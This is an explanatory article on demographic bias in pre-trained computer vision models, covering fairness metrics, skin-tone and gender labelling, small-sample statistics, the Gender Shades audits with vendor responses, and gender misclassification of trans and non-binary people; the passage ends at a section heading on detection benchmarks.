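# Demographic bias in pre-trained vision models: how it misclassifies people and distorts the studies and services built on them

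## How vision models are reused and how their errors are compared across groups

Demographic bias in computer vision is a systematic difference in how a model handles images of people from different groups. The model may fail to detect people from some groups more often, misjudge their gender or age more often, or describe them in different words. Few organisations that use such models train one from scratch, and most build on a pre-trained model, which another developer has trained on a large, general dataset. A fault in that model can affect every downstream application, meaning any task, product or study that relies on the model's output. The subject drew wide attention in 2018, when the Gender Shades audit found that commercial gender classifiers failed most often on darker-skinned women. An audit measures a system's errors for each group, and is often carried out by outsiders who cannot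 see the system's code or data.

Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the word "bias" has an older and wider sense. In statistics, it means any skew between what a method reports and what is true. Fairness researchers ask whether the skew follows a protected attribute such as gender, race or age.

### Pre-training, features and reuse

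A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. A neural network converts this grid, through many layers of arithmetic, into a much shorter list of numbers called the image's features. Training adjusts the network until images with similar content get similar features, and the training task determines which images count as similar. In the early 2010s, researchers trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs, and soon noticed that the resulting features also worked well for tasks that ImageNet's labels did not cover.

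Hand-labelling is slow, so developers moved on to images with captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that two recent models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs. The paper's own model needs neither labels nor captions, and learns in part by matching the features of different crops of the same photograph. The full version has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta, which developed it, compressed it into smaller versions for general use. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) shows how little work reuse can take. The study sorted underwater photographs by fitting a simple statistical classifier to the features of an unchanged 86-million-parameter version, which was derived from a model trained on roughly 1.7 billion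 web images. A developer who does the same with photographs of people inherits whatever the model learned about people from those web images.

Off-the-shelf use means running a model or a paid service without further training. Zero-shot classification needs a model that learned from images and captions together, such as OpenAI's CLIP, because such a model turns both images and text into features. The user types the categories, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and the model picks the phrase whose features are closest to those of the image. Wording affects the result, so users often average over many phrasings. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used 80 templates per category, including "an origami {}". Fine-tuning means training the pre-trained model further on a smaller dataset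 for a particular task. The underwater classifier is a lighter version of this, since only its last step is new.

Researchers have not settled how much fine-tuning a task needs. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that frozen models often do poorly at finding objects in a scene, while Siméoni and colleagues reached record results on that task with the pre-trained part of their system frozen. Whether a model is frozen or fine-tuned matters for bias because the bias can be in the features, the final output, or both. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and notes that intrinsic bias does not always lead to extrinsic bias.

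### What the model is for, and whom its errors harm

Detection finds where in an image the people or faces are. Labelling attaches words to an image or to part of it. Face analysis predicts an attribute, such as gender, age or race, from a face. Face recognition estimates whether two face images show the same person. The system turns each face into a list of features, computes how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold.

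People often confuse the last two. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that critics widely cited two studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. NIST has since split its testing into separate programmes for recognition and analysis (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*).

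The harm an error causes depends on the task. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them. A bad label can insult a whole group, as when an image-recognition system tagged pictures of Black people as "gorillas". Lee and colleagues call this representational harm, as distinct from allocational harm, the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities. In face recognition, who is harmed depends on the use. If a phone wrongly rejects its owner, the owner has to try again, but accepting a stranger defeats the purpose of the lock. Grother and colleagues point out that in a search for passport fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a missed match helps the fraudster.

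### Error rates by group

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences in error rates between groups. Suppose a classifier is right for 99% of 800 people in group A and for 80% of 200 people in group B. It makes 48 errors among the 1,000 people, so its overall accuracy is 95.2%, but 40 of those errors are in group B, which is only a fifth of the people.

Accuracy also mixes two kinds of mistake. A false positive reports something that is absent, and a false negative misses something that is present. Each has its own rate, computed within each group:

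- false positive rate = false positives ÷ all cases where the thing is truly absent
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ all cases where the thing is truly present

Several formal definitions of fairness use these rates. Equalized odds requires both to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires only equal false negative rates, which is equivalent to requiring equal true positive rates, since the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. Demographic parity requires only that the model give the positive answer equally often to each group, whether or not those answers are correct. Lee and colleagues observe that this can force a model to make errors when what it detects is more common in one group.

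Raising a face recognition system's threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. Nearly all such systems use one fixed threshold for everyone, yet Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies compare groups at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. This method makes the groups' false positive rates equal by design, and it measures false negatives under a setup that few systems use. The choice of threshold can also change which group has more false positives. In *The Critics Were Wrong*, a 2020 analysis of NIST's data, the think tank ITIF reported that at least six of the most accurate search algorithms had more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

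### Wrong labels, missed people and uneven choices

In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who supplied their own demographic details, and tested a range of pre-trained models on the images. CLIP often gave the wrong gender to people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use he/him pronouns. Face detectors missed people who use he/him pronouns more often than those who use she/her. For one detector, RetinaFace, part of the reason was missing hair, often due to baldness.

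In a third result, which fits neither description, CLIP chose among 16 gender-related prompts. It picked a gender-neutral one with probability 0.69 for people with he/him pronouns and 0.38 for people with she/her pronouns. A neutral description is true of everyone, so no single answer is a mistake. The fault is in choosing it more often for men, which treats them as the default kind of person. Hall and colleagues give the example of human annotators doing the same when they write "doctor" under a picture of a man and "female doctor" under a picture of a woman.

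Error rates detect wrong labels, but they miss correct labels that a model applies unevenly across groups. Detecting those requires comparing how often each group receives a given label, and that comparison also picks up real differences in what the photographs contain.

An audit that scores only detected faces leaves out the people the detector missed, so it overstates the system's accuracy. Suppose a detector finds 150 of the 200 people in group B, and a classifier then labels 135 of those correctly. The classifier's accuracy is 90%, but only 67.5% of group B received a correct label. The overstatement is largest for the groups the detector misses most often.

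### Self-reported and perceived labels

To compute any rate by group, an auditor must know which group each person belongs to, but photographs rarely carry that information. Dehdashtian and colleagues warn that most demographic labels in vision datasets are annotators' guesses and can serve only as proxies. Labels that an onlooker or a model assigns, like these guesses, are called perceived labels, whereas self-reported labels come from the people in the pictures.

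Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues argue in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) that the choice between self-reported and perceived labels depends on the question. Self-reports suit audits of how a system serves people of a given identity, while perceived labels suit audits of how it responds to people who look a certain way. Perceived labels can also cover large collections of ordinary photographs, for which self-reports are seldom available. But they cannot show that a system misgendered someone, since the annotator may have made the same mistake as the model. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for vision models, therefore records "perceived gender presentation" rather than gender. Xiang and colleagues asked their participants for pronouns, which people already use in public, and for ancestry, which is more stable across countries than race categories.

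Cameras record skin tone, so using it seems to avoid the problem, but the usual scale is poorly suited to the task. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced it in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for white patients. It classifies skin by how easily it burns and tans. The scale originally had four types, and two for darker skin were added in 1988.

*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared volunteers' self-reported Fitzpatrick types with calibrated colour meter readings of their facial skin. Among the 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 white, Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while self-reported race explained 72% with only two categories.

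Photographs were also an unreliable measure of skin lightness. The lightness of one person's face varied by an average of 38 or 39 units between pictures taken in the same room under the same lights, but with different cameras and on different days. The average gap between the two race groups was 13 units. With a single camera and a correction against a grey background, the photographs agreed closely with the meter (a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.45 without those controls).

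Howard and colleagues then showed how a noisy measure of skin lightness can mislead an audit. They simulated face-matching scores that depended on gender, age and true skin lightness, but not race, and used a standard statistical procedure to select the variables that mattered. With the meter's readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of 1,000 runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in only 29.2% and race in 99.6%, because race served as a proxy for the poorly measured lightness.

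This is a strong objection to inferring a cause from skin-type ratings of web photographs, but a weaker one to the simpler finding that a system fails more often on people who look darker in a picture, because an onlooker's rating is close to a direct measure of how dark they look.

Newer work mostly uses the Monk scale, ten tones that the sociologist Ellis Monk devised to cover dark skin better and to separate tone from race. The scale describes how skin looks, and *FACET* warns against using it as a stand-in for race or ethnicity. Fitzpatrick types also do not capture hue, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) lists among the reasons to consider other measures.

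A finer scale is harder to apply. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators following a ten-page protocol chose exactly the same Monk tone 38.8% of the time, though most disagreements were between neighbouring tones. Where annotators live may also affect their ratings. Schumann and colleagues had five photographers in India and five in the United States rate the same people, and the two groups differed significantly on three images. On two of these, the Indian photographers chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. One or two such differences could be chance, since the study tested dozens of images, but ratings from its much larger pool of crowdsourced annotators also varied systematically by region. The study proposes using annotators from several places and collecting more ratings per image.

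### Why a measured gap can mislead

Even with perfect labels, error rates measured on small groups can vary widely by chance. Bias often concentrates in intersectional groups, those defined by two or more attributes, and each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Xiang and colleagues' dataset divides by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin type into 1,234 groups with a median of 9 images each. If a model's true error rate for a group is 20%, a sample of nine images will contain no errors about one time in seven, and four or more errors, a measured rate of at least 44%, about one time in twelve.

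*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap being measured. With nine images and a true error rate of 20%, the typical sampling error is about 13 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points could not be reliably detected. A finding of "no significant difference" for a tiny group is therefore very weak evidence that no gap exists.

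Confidence intervals help, but they have limits. The bootstrap, a common way to compute them, repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that this method is unreliable for extremely small samples. If nine images happen to contain no errors, for example, every resample also contains none, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Testing hundreds of groups creates a different problem, because some gaps may look significant by chance. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they tightened the significance test to account for the number of comparisons. They also compared only groups with at least ten people, so their comparison leaves out everyone in smaller groups.

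The choice of metric can create a gap or hide one. Hall and colleagues studied multi-label classifiers, which decide for each of many labels whether it applies to an image. A popular measure for these is precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence α, the share of images in which the thing is really present:

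precision = α·TPR ÷ (α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR)

A model might detect 80% of neckties and wrongly report a tie in 10% of the images without one, for both men and women. If ties appear in 50% of the men's pictures and 10% of the women's, its precision would be 89% for men and 47% for women. Because the error rates are the same for both groups, this gap comes entirely from ties being more common in the men's pictures. Average precision, which combines precision across all thresholds, has the same defect.

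Hall and colleagues tested how much this matters by running CLIP on Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images with human-written object labels. Following earlier studies, they sorted images into "man" and "woman" by the gendered words in those labels and compared average precision over 364 concepts. They found no significant overall difference with the usual protocol. After they cleaned up the groups and fixed the ratio of positive to negative images at 1 to 5 for both, the model did better on images of men. The gap changed direction for "earring" and "helmet". The cleaning included dropping the words "mother" and "child", which annotators had often used for pairs of animals, and this shrank an apparent gender gap in recognising bears.

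True and false positive rates do not depend on prevalence, and Hall and colleagues recommend either using them or equalising the ratio. Calculating those rates requires a threshold, and CLIP's scores have no natural one. The researchers used a sample of the data to choose a threshold for each concept, but changing the sample moved the thresholds and made some gaps appear or vanish. Their second case study compared two fine-tuned models on household photographs from four continental regions. Many of the largest gaps were for concepts with few images, and for "bookcase", which model looked more biased depended on the choice of protocol.

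The same error rates can look more or less unequal depending on the summary measure. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several measures side by side. If four groups have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a fifth has 10 in 100,000, the worst rate is 10 times the best, about 3.6 times the arithmetic mean and about 6.3 times the geometric mean. All three ratios are correct, so a vendor could quote the smallest and a critic the largest.

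The objects and settings around people in photographs also affect measurements of gender bias. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to guess gender using only a list of the objects in each photograph. On *FACET* it was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then blacked out a random 10% of objects, leaving the people recognisable. This changed the gender bias score by an average of 16.6% for one version of CLIP and 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a small change can look large if the original bias was small. They still show that part of the measured response to gender is a response to surroundings such as handbags, ties and kitchens. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such cues, and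 ask auditors to publish each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the surroundings change.

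## Commercial gender classifiers tested on skin type and on transgender people

The *Gender Shades* audit (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) grew out of an art installation that let people control coloured patterns by moving their heads. Joy Buolamwini was building it as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, the research began after she happened to notice apparent bias in the installation's commercial face-tracking software. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told a US House committee that face software had not detected her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies they tested.

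### The parliamentarians dataset and the 2017 results

Gender classifiers are easy to score because they give one of two answers, but Buolamwini and Gebru lacked suitable test data. They labelled the skin type of people in two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of those in IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience, a gender classification benchmark. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. A classifier could therefore mislabel every darker-skinned woman in Adience and still reach 92% accuracy.

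Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the majority populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the skin-tone range. Governments also publish the portraits under permissive licences. The portraits are easy to classify because they have steady lighting, little variation in pose and neutral or smiling faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

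Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist set the final skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduces the effect of ratings that are off by one. They preferred skin type to race because skin tone varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. Default camera settings also tend to expose lighter skin better. The annotators labelled perceived gender, which they inferred from names, titles and appearance. They used only two gender labels because the vendors' products had only two.

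In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They included a Chinese vendor because earlier research had found that face recognition systems often do better on people from the region where the systems were developed. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender each service got wrong.

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
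|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Reporting results by skin type alone would have obscured part of this disparity. Face++, for example, was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women.

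The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus positive predictive value, which normally means the share of a system's answers that are wrong. But its numbers fit a simpler definition, the share of each group that the service mislabelled. For IBM, 34.7% of roughly 270 darker-skinned women is about 94 people. That is 61% of all IBM's errors, which matches the bottom of the range the paper reports.

Skin type in this benchmark nearly coincides with continent, with 97% of the Europeans lighter-skinned and 86% of the Africans darker-skinned. The European portraits also tend to have higher resolution, so differences in image quality could have caused the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits are consistent in quality and include both skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other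 South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans are lighter-skinned women, so the service's true error rate for them could plausibly be as high as 10%, but that is still less than half of 23.8%.

The South African result makes picture quality an unlikely main cause, but it does not separate the effect of skin tone from that of face shape, hair or makeup, which may also differ between the groups. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged this and suggested that darker skin might be associated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

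### The 2018 retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, two months before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

Microsoft had cut its error rate on darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++ from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM from 34.7% to 17.0%. All three had also cut their overall error rates, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

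Raji and Buolamwini concluded that publicly naming the companies had pushed them to act. The timing supports this, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no measure of how fast an unnamed company was improving. The vendors could also have tuned their systems to this test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released the images, but their paper lists the six parliaments whose members they used, and anyone could download similar portraits. A team of mostly IBM researchers had done so by January 2018, as they describe in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018). There is no evidence that IBM trained its product on those portraits, and its service remained the weakest of the three that had been named. On their own copy of the benchmark, the team found that IBM's August 2018 service misclassified 17.5% of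 dark-skinned women, close to the 17.0% in the retest.

The retest left out faces that a service failed to detect, so the true failure rates may be higher. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all credited broader training data for improvements, but the exact contents of the new datasets remained unclear. Collecting such data also raises a problem of consent. IBM's response to the audit included Diversity in Faces, a dataset of photographs that Flickr users had posted under open licences. Those users had no chance to consent to the use of their photographs in face recognition research.

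### Objections from ITIF and Amazon

In January 2019, many newspaper stories described the Amazon result as bias in face recognition. ITIF's *Note to Press* objected that the audit had tested face analysis, a technology with a different purpose and design. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the Rekognition service, made the same point in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

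This is correct, and a gender error rate does not measure how often a system falsely matches two people. But Grother and colleagues at NIST tested face recognition itself later in 2019 and found demographic gaps there too. Depending on the algorithm, one-to-one comparisons produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

ITIF also argued that the audit was irrelevant to policing because police do not use such software to determine gender. Buolamwini told Congress that regulators should consider face analysis as a whole, and cited a report in The Intercept that IBM had used New York police footage to develop video search by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. That example is evidence that police use appearance-based search, but not that they use gender classification.

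Amazon's other main complaint was that the retest accepted the more likely gender whatever the confidence score. Rekognition returns a score with each answer, and Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% wherever a wrong gender could harm the person in the picture. ITIF pointed to IBM's own version of the test, in which the error rate on darker-skinned women was 3.46% instead of 16.97% because IBM counted only answers above 99% confidence. ITIF attributed the higher figure to the initial study, but it comes from the August 2018 retest.

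A confidence threshold reduces errors by withholding answers. Suppose a service mislabels 30 of 100 women, and only 60 of its answers pass the threshold, 2 of them wrong. The reported error rate falls from 30% to 3.3%, but 40 women get no label. If one group tends to get lower scores, most of the missing answers will be for that group, and in 2017 IBM's scores were lowest for darker-skinned women. A fair report of results at a 99% threshold would therefore give both the error rate and the share of people left unlabelled for each group. Microsoft and Face++ returned labels without scores in 2017, so their customers could not set a threshold.

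AWS added that the researchers had used an outdated version, from before Amazon made major improvements in November 2018. It said it had tested the newer version on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender accuracy between the groups. But the post gives no error rates and no separate result for Black women, the group closest to the one on which the earlier version had failed. The update may well have fixed the problem, but Amazon did not publish enough for outsiders to tell.

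Police practice weakened the argument about recommended settings. The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, was the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, according to Menegus in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined by its only known police client*. The office's spokesperson said it neither set nor used a confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office was using face recognition, not gender classification, so its answer does not affect the audit's numbers, but it does show that a vendor's recommended threshold is a poor guide to how customers use a product. In March 2019, about 45 AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*.

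### Skin tone, hair and makeup as causes

Muthukumar and colleagues tried to find out which features of darker-skinned women's faces led to the errors. Most of the researchers worked for IBM, one of the audited vendors, so they had an interest in the answer. Like outside auditors, though, they could only send images to IBM's service and read the scores. Their copy of the parliamentarians dataset had 1,204 portraits.

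They began with skin tone. A digital image can be split into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and in these portraits light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They could therefore lighten or darken the skin without changing anything else. One method changed the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount. A slower and more realistic method adjusted the spread of brightness values to match that of another person's skin. The researchers then compared the service's scores before and after the change. The scores ran from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with the cutoff at 0.5.

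Lightening dark-skinned women's skin in photos changed 86.6% of their scores by no more than 0.1 with the simple method, and 76.6% with the realistic method. Of 212 dark-skinned women, 5 were classified correctly only after lightening with the simple method, and 9 only after lightening with the realistic method. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The team counted only 33 dark-skinned women whom the service had misclassified, so 9 corrections would be more than a quarter of the errors. The realistic method also produced a small but statistically significant average shift toward "female". And lightening a finished photograph cannot restore detail that the camera lost by underexposing dark skin. The experiment does show that most of the errors remain when only the brightness of the skin changes.

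Hair length looked like a better explanation, because 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. The service correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired dark-skinned women, compared with 90% and 99.5% of light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%, against 46%). Hair length could therefore explain part of the gap, but the service was less accurate for dark-skinned women at either length.

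The team then trained new classifiers on faces cropped tightly to remove hair altogether, and the gap persisted. With features from IBM's face model, accuracy was about 66% for dark-skinned women, 80% for light-skinned women and over 90% for men. With features from a newer network, it was about 80% for dark-skinned women and over 95% for everyone else. A classifier can therefore produce the gap without seeing hair, but IBM's commercial service may still have used hair, since it was a different classifier working from uncropped pictures.

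In the last experiment, the team looked for the parts of a face that were enough for a network to label it female. They could not look inside IBM's product, so they built a simple network and trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, and lip and eye makeup strongly predicted a female label. A network trained on such photographs could easily come to rely on makeup to identify women, and would then do worse on women who wear little. The experiment makes this explanation plausible for the commercial services but cannot confirm it, because their models and training data were closed.

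### Five networks across gender and race groups

Researchers have more control over open models. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) fine-tuned five pre-trained networks, with three basic designs, to classify gender. They trained the networks on FairFace, a set of web photographs assembled to balance seven race groups, and tested them on 10,954 other images from the same set.

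All five networks did worst on Black women. Their average accuracy for Black women was 74.9%, but Inception-v4 performed badly on women of every race and reached only 44% on Black women. Without it, the average was about 83% for Black women, 92% for white women and 95% for Latina women. Because the ranking held across designs, Krishnan and colleagues concluded that no particular architecture caused the disparity.

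The number of training images does not explain the result either. The training set had 6,137 pictures of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, yet the four better networks averaged about 94% on Middle Eastern women. Variety within each group may matter more than its size, but the study did not measure that.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four of the networks on UTKFace, a smaller dataset in which 59% of the people are male. Accuracy on Black women fell to 60.6% on average, and the overall accuracy gap between men and women widened from 7 to 18 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the skew in the data. But UTKFace's training set was also about a ninth the size of FairFace's, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The UTKFace training set had almost equal numbers of Black and white women (1,134 and 1,117), yet accuracy on white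 women was higher, at 70.0%.

Pre-training may have had its own effect on the accuracy gap between women and men. VGG-16 and VGGFace share a design, but VGG-16 was pre-trained on general photographs of objects and VGGFace on a face dataset that was 59.7% male. After the same fine-tuning on FairFace, VGG-16 was slightly more accurate on women than on men (92.3% and 91.6%), while VGGFace was slightly less accurate on women (90.8% and 92.5%). The differences are small but consistent with the pre-training data.

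Krishnan and colleagues proposed face shape as a further cause. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces and used an algorithm to sort the faces into two clusters by the positions of those points. One cluster contained 92% of the Black faces, and the other contained 62.8% of everyone else. When they repeated this with only Black faces, men and women mostly fell into the same cluster, which the researchers took as a sign that Black men and women are harder to tell apart. This is weak evidence, because the positions of the points also depend on the angle of the head, and the researchers never tested whether the networks relied on them.

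Together, the study and the IBM experiments make it unlikely that skin tone alone or a shortage of images of Black women explains the gap. The gap more likely comes from what the networks learn to treat as typical of women's faces, and that would also affect women and men who look unusual for reasons other than race.

### Transgender and non-binary people

The audit of parliamentarians could not have detected errors on transgender people as a group, because its labels recorded how members of parliament appeared to annotators. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) used people's own descriptions of their gender in *How Computers See Gender*. They drew up a list of gender terms with seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances, chose seven terms that were common as Instagram hashtags, and collected 350 public photographs for each. Every picture had to show a single face, at least three-quarters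 visible and free of heavy filters. The researchers stored no usernames, deleted the pictures afterwards, and avoided services such as Face++ that reserved the right to reuse uploaded photographs.

Four of the services they tested had a gender classifier. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each classifier's label matched the hashtag, with trans men counted as male and trans women as female.

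| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| agender, genderqueer, nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The services misclassified trans men more often than the other three groups they could have labelled correctly, and Amazon's classifier labelled 38% of trans men female. With 350 photographs per group, chance could shift these figures by about five percentage points, far less than the 27-point gap between men and trans men. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the training data showed a narrower range of men than of women, and that the classifiers therefore labelled faces outside that range female.

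Where a classifier sets the threshold between "male" and "female" may also matter. Amazon's classifier was right about 76.1% of trans people and Clarifai's about 76.7%, but Clarifai's errors fell about equally on trans men and trans women, while Amazon's fell mostly on trans men. Amazon's classifier also mislabelled more men than women among the photographs tagged simply "man" and "woman". One would expect this pattern from a system that labels ambiguous faces female. If so, moving the threshold would shift errors from trans men to trans women without reducing the total by much.

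The hashtags are imperfect labels. Some people who post under "man" are trans, which would make the measured gap slightly too small. People who tag a selfie "transman" may also differ from trans men who don't use the tag, for instance in how recently they began to transition, so the rates may not hold for trans people in general. The study did not break its results down by skin type, so they don't show how accurately the classifiers label darker-skinned trans women.

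The captions give some idea of what an error can mean to the person in the picture. One trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready, only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Three of the services labelled her male. The researchers note that a correct label could be welcome to someone in her position. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman gives the example of a traveller held up at airport security because the software's guess does not match the gender on their documents.

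### People with no correct label

Scheuerman and colleagues assigned the zeros in the table without measuring them, because the classifiers could answer only male or female, and neither is correct for someone who is agender, genderqueer or non-binary. Better training data, a better network or a different threshold can change which of the two answers a person gets, but cannot make either one right. Of the 2,450 photographs, 1,050 show people for whom neither label is correct, so a classifier that made no mistakes on men and women, trans or not, would still be right only 57% of the time.

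Standard audits do not detect the misclassification of non-binary people because they compute error rates only within the categories that a product offers. People outside those categories are either left out of the test or included under a label that is not theirs. A vendor could therefore equalise every error rate between men and women without classifying non-binary people any more accurately.

Adding a third gender label would not solve the problem, because a face does not show whether someone is non-binary. One agender person in the study wore a T-shirt that read "not cis", meaning that their gender differs from the one assigned at birth. Three services classified this person as male, and Amazon's classified them as female. Withholding low-confidence answers would spare some people a wrong label, but classifiers would still label many non-binary people male or female with high confidence.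 The remaining options are to ask people their gender or to return no gender at all.

The two-way gender split starts in the data. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases that face-analysis researchers had used or cited between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 33 had a gender label for each picture, and 15 of those also had race labels. Another 25 gave only summary figures for the people pictured, and 34 gave no information on race or gender.

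Almost all the gender labels were binary. One database, PubFig, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general or for attractive men. Race categories followed no common scheme. One database divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", another into white, Asian, Black and Indian, and the description of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid". Only 4 of the 33 databases with gender labels included an explanation of how those labels were assigned, and 6 of the 15 with race labels did.

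Only two databases, the parliamentarians benchmark and IBM's Diversity in Faces, cited any source for their gender categories. The parliamentarians benchmark used two genders because existing benchmarks and commercial classifiers did. The convention sustains itself because auditors need labels that match the vendors' two categories, and the resulting dataset passes those categories on to its next users. The study covers databases that academics use, and vendors rarely disclose their own, so its link to the commercial services is indirect. But those services used the same categories. Of ten that Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed in 2019, eight classified gender, all with two values. Only Clarifai named its output "gender appearance", with the values "masculine" and "feminine", which describes something a photograph can show.

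### Vendors withdraw gender labels

Google had no gender classifier for either audit to test, but its image-labelling service attached gendered words to people. It labelled one trans man with long hair and lipstick "lady". In February 2020 Google told developers that the service would stop returning labels such as "man" and "woman" and would use "person" instead, on the grounds that appearance does not reveal gender.

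IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, during the US protests over racial justice, and shut down access to its service. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police that month (Amazon for at least a year) but kept their face-analysis products. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face service would no longer infer gender, age or emotional state. New customers could not use these functions from then on, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Amazon still offers face analysis, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* has a section on it.

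The error rates in both audits therefore describe software from 2017 to 2019, much of which customers can no longer buy. A service that has stopped labeling gender cannot give anyone the wrong label, but outsiders can no longer test it for those errors, and the underlying models' other outputs may still differ for men and women. Developers can still get gender labels from open models such as CLIP, which also makes gender errors.

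## Detecting people: the FACET and FHIBE benchmarks and pedestrian detection

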